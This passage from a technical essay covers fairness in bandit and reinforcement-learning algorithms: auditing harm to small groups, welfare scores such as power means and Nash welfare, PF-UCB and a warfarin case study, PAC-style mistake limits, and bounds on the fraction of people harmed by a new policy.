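These are numbers of people, and repeated visits by the same person count for less than visits by different people.

A smaller test is likely to miss a real loss. With 100 members per policy, the chance of detecting a loss of 0.05 is about 11%. The 95% confidence interval extends about 0.14 either side of the estimate, so even an estimate of zero would be compatible with a loss of about 0.14. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore poor evidence that a small group is safe, and the auditor should report the interval.

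If the experimenter recruits directly from the group, the test needs about 3,200 people instead of 3.2 million. Cousins analyses this kind of sampling, including cases where some groups are more expensive to reach. The experimenter can also adjust the chance of each treatment as results come in. *Stronger Neyman Regret Guarantees for Adaptive Experimental Design* (2025) uses sleeping experts to do this for overlapping groups.

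### Estimating a group's results from logs

An auditor may be able to estimate how another policy would have done without running a new experiment. The log has to record each person's groups, the action they got, the reward, and the probability $p_t$ with which the learner chose that action. The estimated average reward of policy $\pi$ for a group with $n$ logged visits is

$$\hat{V}_g(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t \in g} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{a_t = \pi(x_t)\}\, r_t}{p_t}.$$

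The sum covers only visits by the group's members, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the logged action matches the one $\pi$ would have chosen and 0 otherwise. Dividing by $p_t$ is the same inverse weighting used for the lender's accepted applicants.

Suppose the site showed the weather to a random 5% of islanders. Out of 1,000 island visits, 50 got the weather and 20 of those led to a click. Each click counts as 20 because the chance of getting the weather was 1 in 20, so the estimated click rate if every islander got the weather is $20 \times 20 / 1{,}000 = 0.40$. The 95% confidence interval extends about 0.17 either side. For 49,000 mainland visits with the same 5% chance, it would extend only about 0.02.

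The small group's estimate depends on 50 visits. If the chance of seeing the weather fell to 0.1%, the estimate would depend on about one visit.

Analysts often cap the weights to make estimates more stable, but this biases them. If the site capped each weight at 10, the estimate for the weather would fall from 0.40 to 0.20. The lead story gets 0.10 from islanders, so their apparent loss from seeing it would drop from 0.30 to 0.10. The cap mainly affects actions that the learner rarely takes, so it can hide the mistake the auditor is looking for. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of $n$ usually gives a steadier estimate with much less bias. Here it also gives 0.40, with an interval of about 0.14 on either side.

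### False alarms

If an auditor tests 100 groups that the learner doesn't harm, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, about five will appear to be harmed. The largest apparent loss can look serious. With 100 members per policy in each group and a standard deviation of 0.5, it would typically be about 0.18 per visit.

The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 100 groups, this raises the number of members needed to detect a loss of 0.05 from about 1,600 to 3,700 per policy. With a million groups, the number is about 7,900. The required number therefore grows slowly as groups are added, but dividing the population into a million groups leaves very few people in each.

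Checking the same groups every week also increases the number of false alarms, unless the auditor uses a test designed for repeated checks. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* cites such tests by Chugg and colleagues (2023) for auditing models already in use.

Choosing groups after looking at the results also causes false alarms, because the auditor will tend to pick groups that did badly by chance. Brodkey and colleagues set aside about 10% of their data for choosing groups, then kept the groups fixed while they tested on the rest. An auditor can similarly use complaints or early logs to decide which groups to examine, then use later data to estimate the harm. Someone still has to name the groups, which isn't always possible.

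## Combining the groups' results into one judgement

To choose between a policy that is better for most people and one that is better for a few, the operator needs both each group's results and a rule for weighing a gain to one group against a loss to another. Suppose policy X gives 99% of people an average reward of 0.9 and the other 1% an average of 0.01, while policy Y gives everyone 0.85. Some standard scores are higher for X and others for Y.

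### Scoring the two policies

Most of these scores are power means. If group $g$ has an average reward of $u_g$ and a weight of $w_g$, and the weights add up to 1, the power mean is

$$W_p = \Big(\sum_g w_g\, u_g^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Here $p$ is a number the operator chooses, and a lower $p$ gives low rewards more influence. When $p = 1$, the result is the ordinary average, which ranks policies in the same order as total reward does. As $p$ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, a form of Nash welfare. When $p = -1$, it is the harmonic mean, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the reward of the worst-off group.

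| Score | Policy X | Policy Y | Y scores higher if a 1% group gets less than | Y scores higher if a 0.1% group gets less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, weighted by population | 0.891 | 0.85 | Never | Never |
| Geometric mean, weighted by population | 0.860 | 0.85 | 0.003 | $10^{-25}$ |
| Harmonic mean, weighted by population | 0.476 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.015 |
| Geometric mean, equal weight per group | 0.095 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
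| Minimum | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The last two columns show how low the small group's reward must be, with everyone else at 0.9, before Y scores higher. The population-weighted geometric mean gives a very small group almost no protection, despite its reputation for fairness. If the group were 0.1% of the population, its reward would have to be practically zero to change the result. With population weights and a group that is 1% of the population, Y scores higher than X only when $p$ is below about −0.1.

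Each score has an advantage. The arithmetic mean counts a unit of reward equally whoever gets it. Every power mean with $p$ below 1 rises when a small amount of reward moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one. The geometric mean depends on proportions, so doubling one person's reward makes up for halving another's. The minimum guarantees that other people's good results can't offset one person's poor result, but it ignores everyone but the worst-off person, so a policy that gave everyone 0.02 would have a higher minimum than X.

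*On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Cousins, Asadi and colleagues, 2024) also describes Gini welfare, which sorts the groups from worst off to best off and gives more weight to the worse-off groups. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, X scores 0.277.

A floor works differently. The operator picks a minimum $c$ and then looks for the policy that solves

$$\max \sum_g s_g u_g \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_g \ge c \ \text{ for every group } g,$$

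where $s_g$ is the group's share. With $c = 0.5$, X fails and Y passes. A floor is easy to explain to the people it protects, and a group's size doesn't affect what it is owed. But it gives no credit for raising the 1% from 0.01 to 0.49, and if $c$ is higher than any policy can achieve, every policy fails.

### Weights and units

The result depends on the groups' weights as well as the formula. If both groups count equally, even the arithmetic mean favours Y, because X's score falls to 0.455. Equal weights protect a small group well, but they make the result depend on how the analyst draws the groups. If the analyst divides the 99% into at least 78 equal subgroups, all with a reward of 0.9, X has the higher geometric mean again, although nobody's reward has changed. The operator should therefore choose the groups and their weights before seeing which policy they favour.

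The geometric mean has an advantage when groups' rewards aren't on the same scale. If the news site records each islander's click as a tenth of a click, every policy's geometric mean falls by the same factor, so the policies' ranking stays the same. The same change can alter the ranking under the arithmetic mean or the minimum.

However, a single group with a reward of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and negative rewards make it meaningless. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) avoids these problems by multiplying each person's loss by a number $\lambda$, taking the exponential, and adding up the results. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, minimizing this sum amounts to minimizing the total loss. When $\lambda$ is very large, only the largest loss matters. If the loss is 1 minus the reward, Y does better than X once $\lambda$ is above about 3.3.

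### The case for the total and the case for priority

Out of every hundred people, ninety-nine get 0.05 more under X than under Y, a combined gain of 4.95, and one gets 0.84 less. A utilitarian holds that everyone's wellbeing matters equally, so a larger total gain outweighs a smaller loss. On this view, choosing Y treats the ninety-nine as if their wellbeing mattered less than the other person's.

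This argument applies to wellbeing, but a recorded reward may measure something else, such as income. An extra £100 usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, so a utilitarian comparing incomes could prefer Y. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs* shows that its score is a utilitarian total once a curved function converts each person's loss into utility. Two people can therefore agree on a score while disagreeing about why low rewards should get extra weight.

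The philosopher John Rawls rejected the total as a basis for justice. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarizes his theory, people should choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in it. Rawls argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties for everyone, then allow economic inequalities only if these were of greatest benefit to the least well-off and attached to positions open to all. Maximizing the minimum reward adopts only the priority for the least well-off, and Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions.

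The earlier argument for using the total relied on someone who didn't know whether she would be an islander or a mainlander. In a game that Cousins and colleagues describe, she should maximize the average if her place is drawn at random, but the minimum if an opponent will pick the worst place for her.

*Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) reports two well-known objections to Rawls's theory. Robert Nozick considered it too averse to risk, and John Harsanyi considered it unsuitable as a basis for morality. Cousins and colleagues also point out a practical difficulty. If some people are very hard to help, a policy that maximizes the minimum may spend everything on them.

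Prioritarians fall between these two. They hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, but that a large enough benefit to others can still outweigh it. Power means quantify this priority. A small gain to someone at 0.01 counts 90 times as much as the same gain to someone at 0.9 under the geometric mean, and 8,100 times as much under the harmonic mean. At the value of $p$ where X and Y tie, the factor is about 140. Anyone using a power mean to choose between these policies can ask whether they would give the worst-off that much priority.

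Different axioms lead to different scores, so axioms don't settle which score to use. *Social Choice with Changing Preferences* (2020) gives conditions under which a long-run planner's reward has to agree with utilitarianism. In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan (2023) give four conditions that only Nash welfare satisfies, up to a rescaling that preserves its ranking. One condition is that the ranking of two policies may depend only on the ratio of each person's rewards under them. A utilitarian would reject this condition, since doubling a reward of 0.001 adds far less to the total than doubling a reward of 0.4.

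### Nash regret protects rounds

Some researchers build these scores into regret. Barman and colleagues replace the average reward with a geometric mean over rounds, and call the shortfall Nash regret:

$$\mathrm{NR}_T = \mu^* - \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}[\mu(a_t)]\Big)^{1/T}.$$

*p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits* (Krishna, John et al., 2024) generalizes Nash regret to p-mean regret, which can use any power mean over rounds. Suppose a trial has 10,000 patients, the best drug has an average benefit of 0.9, and each of the first 100 patients has an expected benefit of only 0.1. If everyone else gets the best drug, average regret is 0.008 per patient. Nash regret is 0.020, p-mean regret with $p = -1$ is 0.067, and regret based on the minimum is 0.8. Lowering $p$ makes the harm to the early patients more visible.

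These measures protect people who arrive in a bad round, but not a named group. Krishna and colleagues describe their approach as "treating each round as a distinct agent", but in the plain bandit each round's expected reward is an average over everyone who might arrive. A news site that always shows the lead story has an expected reward of 0.492 in every round, the same as the best single headline. Its Nash regret and its p-mean regret for every $p$ are therefore zero, even though every islander gets the wrong headline.

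Nash regret is also lower when a loss is left to chance than when it is certain for particular people, even if the same number of people lose. Suppose one drug has an average benefit of 0.9 and the other has none. If 50 patients are certain to get the useless drug, their zeros make the geometric mean zero, however well everyone else does. If 100 patients instead each have an even chance of either drug, about 50 still get the useless one, but each patient's expected benefit is 0.45, so their geometric mean is also 0.45.

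This is why the standard UCB algorithm can do so badly on Nash regret. Krishna and colleagues cite a case where its Nash regret is $1 - 1/T$, almost the highest possible. The algorithm by Barman and colleagues starts by choosing actions at random, so that every early patient has some chance of getting the best one, and then switches to a modified UCB. With two drugs, the first version of their algorithm chooses at random for about 8,200 patients out of 10,000, and for about 101,000 out of a million. An improved version has Nash regret at most of order $\sqrt{K\log T/T}$, which is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible guarantee for average regret.

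Giving more weight to bad rounds makes the guarantees weaker. Krishna and colleagues prove bounds on regret that shrink like $T^{-1/2}$ when $p$ is between 0 and 1, like $T^{-1/4}$ when $p = -1$, and like $T^{-1/8}$ when $p = -2$. For a million rounds, these factors are 0.001, 0.03 and 0.18, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of actions. The proofs also assume that every action's expected reward is at least a stated minimum. With two actions and a million rounds, this minimum is well above 1, the largest possible reward, so the theorem doesn't cover any problem of that size.

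*Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2026) gives better rates when an action's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features. The bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$ for every fixed $p$, although for negative $p$ it includes an extra factor of $d^{|p|/2}\max(1,|p|)$. With ten features and $p = -2$, that factor is 20. Individual results can be negative, but every action must have a non-negative expected reward, so the theory doesn't cover a treatment that does more harm than good on average.

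### Sharing the exploration at the clinic

Baek and Farias apply Nash welfare to groups, which makes it relevant to the clinic where A's patients did nearly all the exploration. They use a theory of bargaining that John Nash published in 1950. Each party has a fallback, which is what it gets if there is no agreement. Nash set four conditions for a fair agreement:

- No other possible agreement makes one party better off without making another worse off.
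- Parties in identical positions get identical gains.
- Changing the units or zero point of one party's utility doesn't change the agreement.
- Removing possible agreements that the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change it either.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four conditions. It chooses the agreement with the largest product of gains over the fallbacks.

At the clinic, a group's fallback is its regret if served alone, $4\log T$ for A and $2.86\log T$ for B. If B's patients undergo a fraction $x$ of the $8\log T$ trials, at a loss of 0.7 each compared with 0.5 for A's patients, the gains are

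$$\text{A: } 4x\log T, \qquad \text{B: } (2.86 - 5.6x)\log T.$$

The product is largest when $x$ is about 0.26. With a million visits, about 28 of the 110 trials are then on B's patients. The table compares this division with three others, showing regret and gains in multiples of $\log T$.

| What the clinic aims for | Trials on A's patients | A's regret | B's regret | Total regret | A's gain | B's gain |
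|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total regret | 100% | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 2.86 |
| Largest product of gains (Nash) | 74% | 2.98 | 1.43 | 4.41 | 1.02 | 1.43 |
| Largest minimum gain | 70% | 2.81 | 1.67 | 4.48 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Lowest worst-group regret | 58% | 2.33 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 1.67 | 0.52 |

The last two rows differ because equal regret doesn't mean equal gain. B would have had less regret than A if each were served alone, so equalizing their regret means B gains less from sharing than A does.

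The clinic can't calculate these divisions in advance because it doesn't know the rewards. Baek and Farias's algorithm, PF-UCB, estimates them as it goes:

1. It uses the current estimates to calculate what share of the trials of each inferior treatment each group should undergo.
2. It lists every treatment that has the highest upper confidence bound for at least one group.
3. When a patient arrives, it looks for a treatment on this list that the patient can take and that the patient's group has tried no more than its share requires.
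4. If there is one, the patient gets it. Otherwise, the patient gets the available treatment with the best average result so far.

Baek and Farias prove that PF-UCB achieves the Nash solution in the long run, relative to $\log T$. In their simulation of 3,000 visits, it had 4.7% more total regret than KL-UCB. The price of fairness, which is the fraction of the total gain that the groups gave up, was 6.5%. The table implies higher long-run values for both, 10% and 14% respectively.

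For $G$ groups, they prove that the price of fairness is at most

$$1 - r\,\frac{2\sqrt{G}-1}{G},$$

where $r$ compares the largest gain each group could get without making any other group worse off. It is the smallest of these gains divided by the largest. At the clinic $r$ is about 0.71, so the bound is 35%. If $r = 1$, the bound is 25% for four groups and 81% for a hundred. A rule that maximizes the minimum gain has a weaker guarantee, because the share of the total gain it is sure to keep falls like $1/G$ instead of $1/\sqrt{G}$.

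The actual price of fairness depends heavily on which groups share which actions. Baek and Farias generated random problems in which each group had a 50% chance of access to each action. The median price fell from 7.3% with three groups to 1.5% with fifty. In a deliberately lopsided arrangement, where one group could use every action and the others only two each, it rose from 33% to 52%.

There are also problems where the Nash solution gives no guidance. If treatment 1 is the best for A, A can't gain from sharing under any policy, as the earlier example with a reward of 0.6 showed. The product of gains is then zero for every policy, good or bad.

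### The warfarin study

Baek and Farias also used data on 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose can vary tenfold between patients. They grouped doses into low, medium and high, and calculated how a learner would divide exploration among three racial groups. The figures are multiples of $\log T$.

| Race group | Regret if served alone | Gain with lowest total regret | Gain with Nash solution |
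|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.6 | 23.7 | 25.6 |
| B | 74.8 | 69.2 | 49.4 |
| C | 78.6 | 7.6 | 24.6 |
| All | 179.1 | 100.4 | 99.6 |

Group C's gain more than tripled, while the total gain fell by only 0.8%. (The paper's discussion names B as the group that benefits, but its figures show C.) Group B's gain fell by more than a quarter but was still the largest of the three. When Baek and Farias divided patients by age instead, the gain for those under 70 rose from 13.1 to 15.4 and the total gain fell by 6.1%.

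This is good evidence that a fairer division can add little to total regret, but PF-UCB wasn't tested on patients. Baek and Farias fitted a model to the data, treated the model as the truth, and calculated the long-run results. They also simplified each patient to a few two-valued features. The table gives group totals, so it doesn't show how much an average member of group C gained.

### Minimizing the worst group's regret

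Blanchard and Goyal study how to minimize worst-group regret, the aim in the last row of the clinic table. Their algorithm, Col-UCB, keeps a list of actions that might still be best for some group. In each round it spreads as many trials as possible across this list while keeping the estimated loss to any one group below a limit. The limit falls as data accumulates. Its worst-case result is within a factor of order $\log^2 T$ of the best possible.

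In the model, every group takes an action in every round, so no group is small. When groups differ in size, an operator who wants to protect a small one should minimize the largest of the groups' regrets per visit instead of the largest of their total regrets.

### Policies with lasting effects

When actions affect what happens next, a group's reward depends on a whole sequence of decisions. Cousins and colleagues use small examples to show why this complicates learning. Suppose one action gives the first group a reward of 1 and the second group 0, and another does the reverse. The policy that maximizes the lower of the two groups' average rewards chooses each action half the time, so both groups average 0.5. We can't tell whether one choice was a mistake without knowing how often the policy makes the other.

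A third action could give both groups a utility of two-thirds, which is better than alternating between their favourite actions. But if each group ran its own learner, the learners probably wouldn't test this action enough, because it is neither group's favourite. The best policy also depends on where the groups start. If one group starts with an advantage, the best policy favours the other to compensate.

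For these reasons, Cousins and colleagues say that the usual regret analysis doesn't readily apply here. They instead require a learner, at each step, either to signal that it is exploring or to output a policy whose chosen welfare score is close to the best possible. With high probability, all the policies it outputs must meet that standard, and the number of exploratory steps must stay below a limit.

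Mandal and Gan define a regret for such problems that scores the learner's whole policy in each episode (one course of treatment, for example). The drawback is that, in the example with two groups, a learner that alternated between serving one group and the other from episode to episode would have a minimum of zero every time, although both groups would average 0.5 in the long run.

Mandal and Gan's regret bound for Nash welfare grows exponentially with the number of parties, while their bounds for the minimum and Gini scores don't. Much of this difference arises because Nash welfare multiplies the parties' rewards. If $n$ parties can each earn up to $H$ in an episode, the product can be as large as $H^n$. When each upper bound is divided by the largest possible value of its own score, the bound for Nash welfare is only $n$ times the one for the minimum.

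They also prove that the best Nash policy gives each of the $n$ parties at least $1/n$ of what it would get under the policy with the highest minimum. This protection is weak when there are many parties, since with a hundred, one could get as little as 1% of that amount.

A different approach limits the gap between groups' expected rewards. The algorithm in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Satija, Lazaric and colleagues, 2023) keeps this gap within a permitted limit throughout learning, with high probability, and still has sublinear regret. It has to start from a policy that the operator already knows to be within the limit by some margin, because otherwise it could exceed the limit in its first episode.

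Limiting the gap between groups can make people worse off without helping anyone. In one example from Satija and colleagues, two groups have to cross a grid, and one moves less reliably than the other. The algorithm satisfies the limit by sending the reliable group on a longer route. A policy that gave everyone 0.01 would also satisfy the limit, because it would have no gap, but requiring at least 0.5 for everyone would rule it out.

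### The price of fairness over time

*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) finds that whether fairness lowers total reward, as many discussions assume it must, depends on how far ahead the decision-maker looks. In the paper's model, a lender chooses whom to lend to, and borrowers' credit scores rise if they repay and fall if they default. The fairness rule limits the difference between two groups' average scores after the loans. The price of fairness is the fraction of the lender's profit lost because of the rule, so it doesn't measure borrowers' welfare.

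With a single round of lending, a rule that limits the gap between the groups' average scores can cost the lender close to 100% of its profit, even when the groups are almost identical. Suppose 1% of group A would probably repay, nobody in group B would, and A's average score is already above B's by the maximum the rule allows. Every loan that is likely to succeed would raise A's expected average further, so the rule forbids all the profitable loans. This hurts the lender and the borrowers in A without helping B.

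With many rounds, the lender can invest in people who are unprofitable now but whose scores should rise. Its early losses are limited, and once these borrowers reach the top score, it earns the highest possible profit from them. Jabbari and Wang prove that this can make the price low or zero. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, the investment policy narrowed the gap and earned more total profit than the three alternatives, including one that maximized immediate profit.

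The assumptions favour this result. In one version, people the lender might invest in almost never default, their chance of default falls by at least two-thirds after each success, and borrowers with the top score always repay. The policy in that version stops lending to anyone who defaults, so one unlucky default can exclude someone for good. In both versions, the lender never lends to people whose scores would fall on average, and the permitted gap has to be wide enough to allow for them. The price of fairness can therefore be low even when some people are permanently excluded.

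### When helping the worst-off raises the average

In *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics*, Wu, Abebe and colleagues (2025) ask whether prioritising the worst-off conflicts with high average welfare in the long run. In their model, a planner can help $M$ of $N$ people in each period. People who get help become better off, and everyone else becomes worse off. The model includes a "Matthew effect", under which better-off people gain at least as much from help as worse-off people do, and lose no more without it.

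The paper compares two policies. The "Rawlsian" one always helps the people with the lowest welfare. The "utilitarian" one always helps the people for whom help makes the largest immediate difference, who in this model tend to be the best-off. Let $f^+$ be the largest gain from help, and let $g^-$ and $g^+$ be the smallest and largest losses without it. If the planner has enough resources to keep everyone from sinking, the average gains per period in the long run are

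$$\text{Rawlsian: } \frac{M}{N}f^+ - \frac{N-M}{N}g^-, \qquad \text{utilitarian: } \frac{M}{N}f^+ - \frac{N-M}{N}g^+.$$

Suppose the planner can help 10 people out of 100 in each period. A person who gets help gains between 10 and 12, and a person who doesn't loses between 0.5 and 1. The utilitarian policy ends up helping the same 10 people forever. They gain 12 per period while the other 90 lose 1, so the average gain is 0.3 per person. The Rawlsian policy raises everyone to a level where those who go without help lose only 0.5, and the average gain is 0.75.

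The result reverses under what Wu and colleagues call a ruin condition, when the planner has too few resources to keep everyone's welfare from falling. Helping whoever is worst off then raises their welfare only briefly, and concentrating help on a few people gives a higher average. The result also depends on the Matthew effect. In simulations where everyone lost the same amount without help, the two policies tied, and where better-off people lost more, the utilitarian policy did better.

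The policy called utilitarian looks only one period ahead, so this result doesn't refute utilitarianism. A utilitarian who cared about the long run would choose the Rawlsian policy whenever it had the higher average. In this model, the result also doesn't depend on giving priority to the worst-off, as long as help doesn't keep going to the same few people. Wu and colleagues prove that helping people at random has the same long-run average as the Rawlsian policy, although it took longer to get there in their simulations.

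An evaluation that stops too early can pick the wrong policy. Wu and colleagues ran simulations that started from the incomes of 39,720 people in a US survey, combined into 206 simulated individuals. The Rawlsian policies had lower average welfare than the utilitarian ones at first but overtook them after a few hundred periods, which would be decades if each period were a month. Wu and colleagues chose the effects of help themselves, so the simulation doesn't show how long the reversal would take in practice.

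Governments already make this kind of choice. Wu and colleagues report that in 2020 Austria began using an algorithm to predict jobseekers' chances of returning to work, and offered the most support to people with intermediate chances. To predict the long-run effect of such a policy, a planner needs to know how much people at each level gain from support and how quickly they decline without it. Wu and colleagues suggest estimating these quantities from small pilot experiments and studies that follow the same people over time.

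## Measuring harm when the groups are unknown

Group regret reveals losses only in the groups an auditor has listed, and the auditor can't always list the right ones. Two kinds of measure need no list. One limits how many severe mistakes a learner makes, whoever they affect. The other estimates how many individuals are worse off under a policy than they would have been under an alternative.

### Severe mistakes that regret allows

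Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, object that regret counts a drug's rare severe complications the same as its frequent minor side effects if the total harm is equal.

A learner can stay within a regret cap and keep making severe mistakes forever. Suppose regret after $T$ patients is capped at $\sqrt{T}$, and giving a patient the worst treatment instead of the best adds 1 to regret. The learner could give the worst treatment to every patient whose number is a perfect square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and the best treatment to everyone else. It would make 1,000 of these mistakes by the millionth patient and 10,000 by the hundred-millionth, without ever exceeding the cap.

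That learner is unrealistic, but ordinary learners also keep making mistakes indefinitely. In a standard UCB algorithm, an action's uncertainty bonus grows slowly while the action goes untried, so the learner eventually retries every action, however poorly it has performed.

Dann and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee both sublinear expected regret and, with high probability, a finite number of mistakes on every problem with two actions. To make only finitely many mistakes, a learner must eventually give up on the worse action for good, but after a run of bad luck it may drop the better one instead. Even if this is unlikely, it makes expected regret grow linearly.

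### Capping mistakes of every size

For a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, the designer picks an error size $\varepsilon$ and a small failure probability $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's error exceeds $\varepsilon$ in no more than a stated, finite number of episodes. An episode could be one course of treatment. The error in an episode is the expected reward of the best policy minus that of the policy the learner used.

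A learner can meet this standard and still lose $\varepsilon/2$ in every episode. Many PAC algorithms behave similarly because they stop learning once their error is below $\varepsilon$.

The uniform-PAC guarantee, which Dann and colleagues introduced, limits errors of every size at once. If $N_\varepsilon$ is the number of episodes with an error above $\varepsilon$, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(N_\varepsilon \le F(1/\varepsilon, \log(1/\delta)) \ \text{ for every } \varepsilon > 0\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

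where $F$ is a polynomial. Suppose $F$ is $10/\varepsilon^2$ and the largest possible error is 1. Then, unless the guarantee fails, at most 40 episodes have an error above 0.5, at most 1,000 have an error above 0.1, and at most 100,000 have an error above 0.01, however long the learner runs.

A cap on regret follows, because we can add up the largest errors that the guarantee allows. Steier gives the general formula. With $F = C/\varepsilon^2$ and at least $C$ episodes, it becomes

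$$R(T) \le \int_0^1 \min\{T,\, C/\varepsilon^2\}\, d\varepsilon = 2\sqrt{CT} - C.$$

For $C = 10$ and a million episodes, regret is at most about 6,300. But low regret doesn't limit the number of large errors. The learner that fails every patient whose number is a perfect square has low regret but makes infinitely many errors of size 1.

Dann and colleagues also present an algorithm, UBEV, that achieves a uniform-PAC guarantee. Its uncertainty bonus depends on how often it has tried an action in a given situation and doesn't grow while the action goes untried, so UBEV can permanently stop taking a bad action.

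The proven caps are very high, though. Suppose a treatment has five patient states, three options and ten decisions per course. If we set the constant to 1 and ignore logarithmic factors, UBEV's cap is about 750,000 courses with an error above a tenth of the maximum, which gives no protection in a trial with 500 patients. Some older PAC algorithms are even slower. With the settings their theory requires, three of them would not have changed their policy once in the ten million episodes that Dann and colleagues simulated.

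There is also no limit on mistakes in the runs where the guarantee fails. An operator who knows roughly how many patients to expect can make these runs very rare by choosing a small enough $\delta$. With a million patients and $\delta$ set to one in a million, these runs add at most 1 to expected regret. If the cap is proportional to $\log(1/\delta)$, lowering $\delta$ from 5% to one in a million multiplies the cap by less than five.

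### Limiting how bad a late round can be

A uniform-PAC guarantee limits the number of severe mistakes but not when they happen. The ten-millionth patient could still get the worst treatment. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, consider this unacceptable in clinical trials, where patients should get better treatment as data accumulate. They propose a guarantee that limits the error $\Delta_t$ in every round $t$:

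$$\Pr\big(\Delta_t \le F(\delta, t) \ \text{ for every } t\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

$F$ is useful only if it shrinks as $t$ grows. Liu and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee a rate faster than $1/\sqrt{t}$ on every bandit problem.

Suppose the limit is $\sqrt{10/t}$. An error above $\varepsilon$ is then possible only before round $10/\varepsilon^2$, so the earlier uniform-PAC caps follow automatically.

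| Size of error | Uniform-PAC: most rounds with a larger error | Last-iterate: no larger error from this round on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Successive elimination, which drops an action once the evidence against it is strong enough, achieves the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Standard UCB algorithms have no guarantee of this kind because they keep returning to bad actions. A variant called lil'UCB has a near-optimal uniform-PAC guarantee, but its error in some late rounds is at least of order $t^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, that is about 0.03 around the millionth round, compared with 0.001 for the best possible rate.

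Liu and colleagues' method gives a stronger guarantee, but they say that UCB-type algorithms typically have lower regret at first. Their method also has to compare every possible policy when actions affect what happens next. For the treatment with five states, three options and ten decisions, that means $3^{50}$ policies, or about $7 \times 10^{23}$.

The learners in the earlier treatment example also dropped actions for good, which is how they excluded whole groups. Elimination is much safer than stopping after three failures because it requires strong evidence. But if patients' needs change later, a learner that has dropped a treatment won't detect that it has become the better one.

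### Whether the limits protect a small group

Neither guarantee limits how the mistakes are distributed across groups. If 40 episodes can have an error above 0.5, all 40 can involve members of the same group. A fixed limit is still better than a regret cap, which lets the number of severe mistakes grow with $\sqrt{T}$. With a limit of 40, a learner can't make errors above 0.5 on every member of a group of 1,000.

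That protection depends on calculating the error for the patient who actually arrives. Dann and colleagues and Liu and colleagues instead average each episode's error over the possible starting states. Suppose 1% of patients arrive with a severe form of an illness, and the policy fails them completely while treating everyone else perfectly. Each episode's error is then 0.01. With $F = 10/\varepsilon^2$, the guarantee allows 100,000 of these episodes, in which about 1,000 severely ill patients get the worst treatment.

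| Group's share | Episodes in which the policy can fail the whole group | Group members failed | Group members failed if the error is calculated for each patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 10 million | 10,000 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 1 billion | 100,000 | 10 |

Averaging over starting states therefore brings back the problem with regret caps, which is that they can miss harm to a small group. The last-iterate limit of $\sqrt{10/t}$ gives the same figures, since it doesn't fall to 0.01 until round 100,000.

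The last column assumes the same $F$, which is optimistic. A guarantee for each patient normally needs a higher cap, because the learner has to learn about every kind of patient.

Steier describes a related tool, the policy certificate, an upper limit on the current policy's error that the operator calculates from the data in each episode. Steier recommends deploying a policy only when this limit is below a chosen tolerance. If the operator calculated it for the arriving patient's starting state, a high value would indicate that the learner still had too little data on patients like this one.

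Even then, the error is an average over patients who look the same to the learner. One of them may do better under the policy while another does worse.

### Counting the people made worse off

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, studies the fraction negatively affected, which is the proportion of individuals whose outcome is worse under a new policy than it would have been under the old one. For an outcome that is either good (1) or bad (0), this is

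$$\mathrm{FNA} = \Pr(Y_{\text{old}} = 1,\ Y_{\text{new}} = 0),$$

where $Y_{\text{old}}$ and $Y_{\text{new}}$ are the same person's outcomes under the two policies.

No experiment can observe the same person under both policies at once, so none can measure this fraction directly. Suppose a randomized trial finds that 90% of people do well under the old policy and 90% under the new one. The 10% who do badly could be the same people under both policies, or completely different people.

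| | If the same people do badly | If different people do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Do well under both | 90% | 80% |
| Do well only under the old policy (harmed) | 0% | 10% |
| Do well only under the new policy (helped) | 0% | 10% |
| Do badly under both | 10% | 0% |

Both columns predict the same trial results, so the fraction harmed could be anywhere from 0 to 10%, and enrolling more people wouldn't narrow the range. In general, if a proportion $a$ do well under the old policy and $b$ under the new one,

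$$\max(0,\, a-b) \ \le\ \mathrm{FNA}\ \le\ \min(a,\, 1-b).$$

According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), combining data with credible assumptions generally yields a set of possible values. Economists call this partial identification.

The range of possible values for the proportion of patients harmed can be very wide. Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, cite a lung cancer trial in which 67.2% of patients who got a new drug combination had a severe adverse event, compared with 65.8% of the placebo group. From these rates alone, the proportion of patients who would have a severe event only with the new combination could be anywhere from 1.4% to 34.2%.

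### Narrowing the range with background data

Kallus narrows the range by using what is known about people before treatment, such as their age or medical history. He calculates the limits separately for each type of person $X$ and then averages them:

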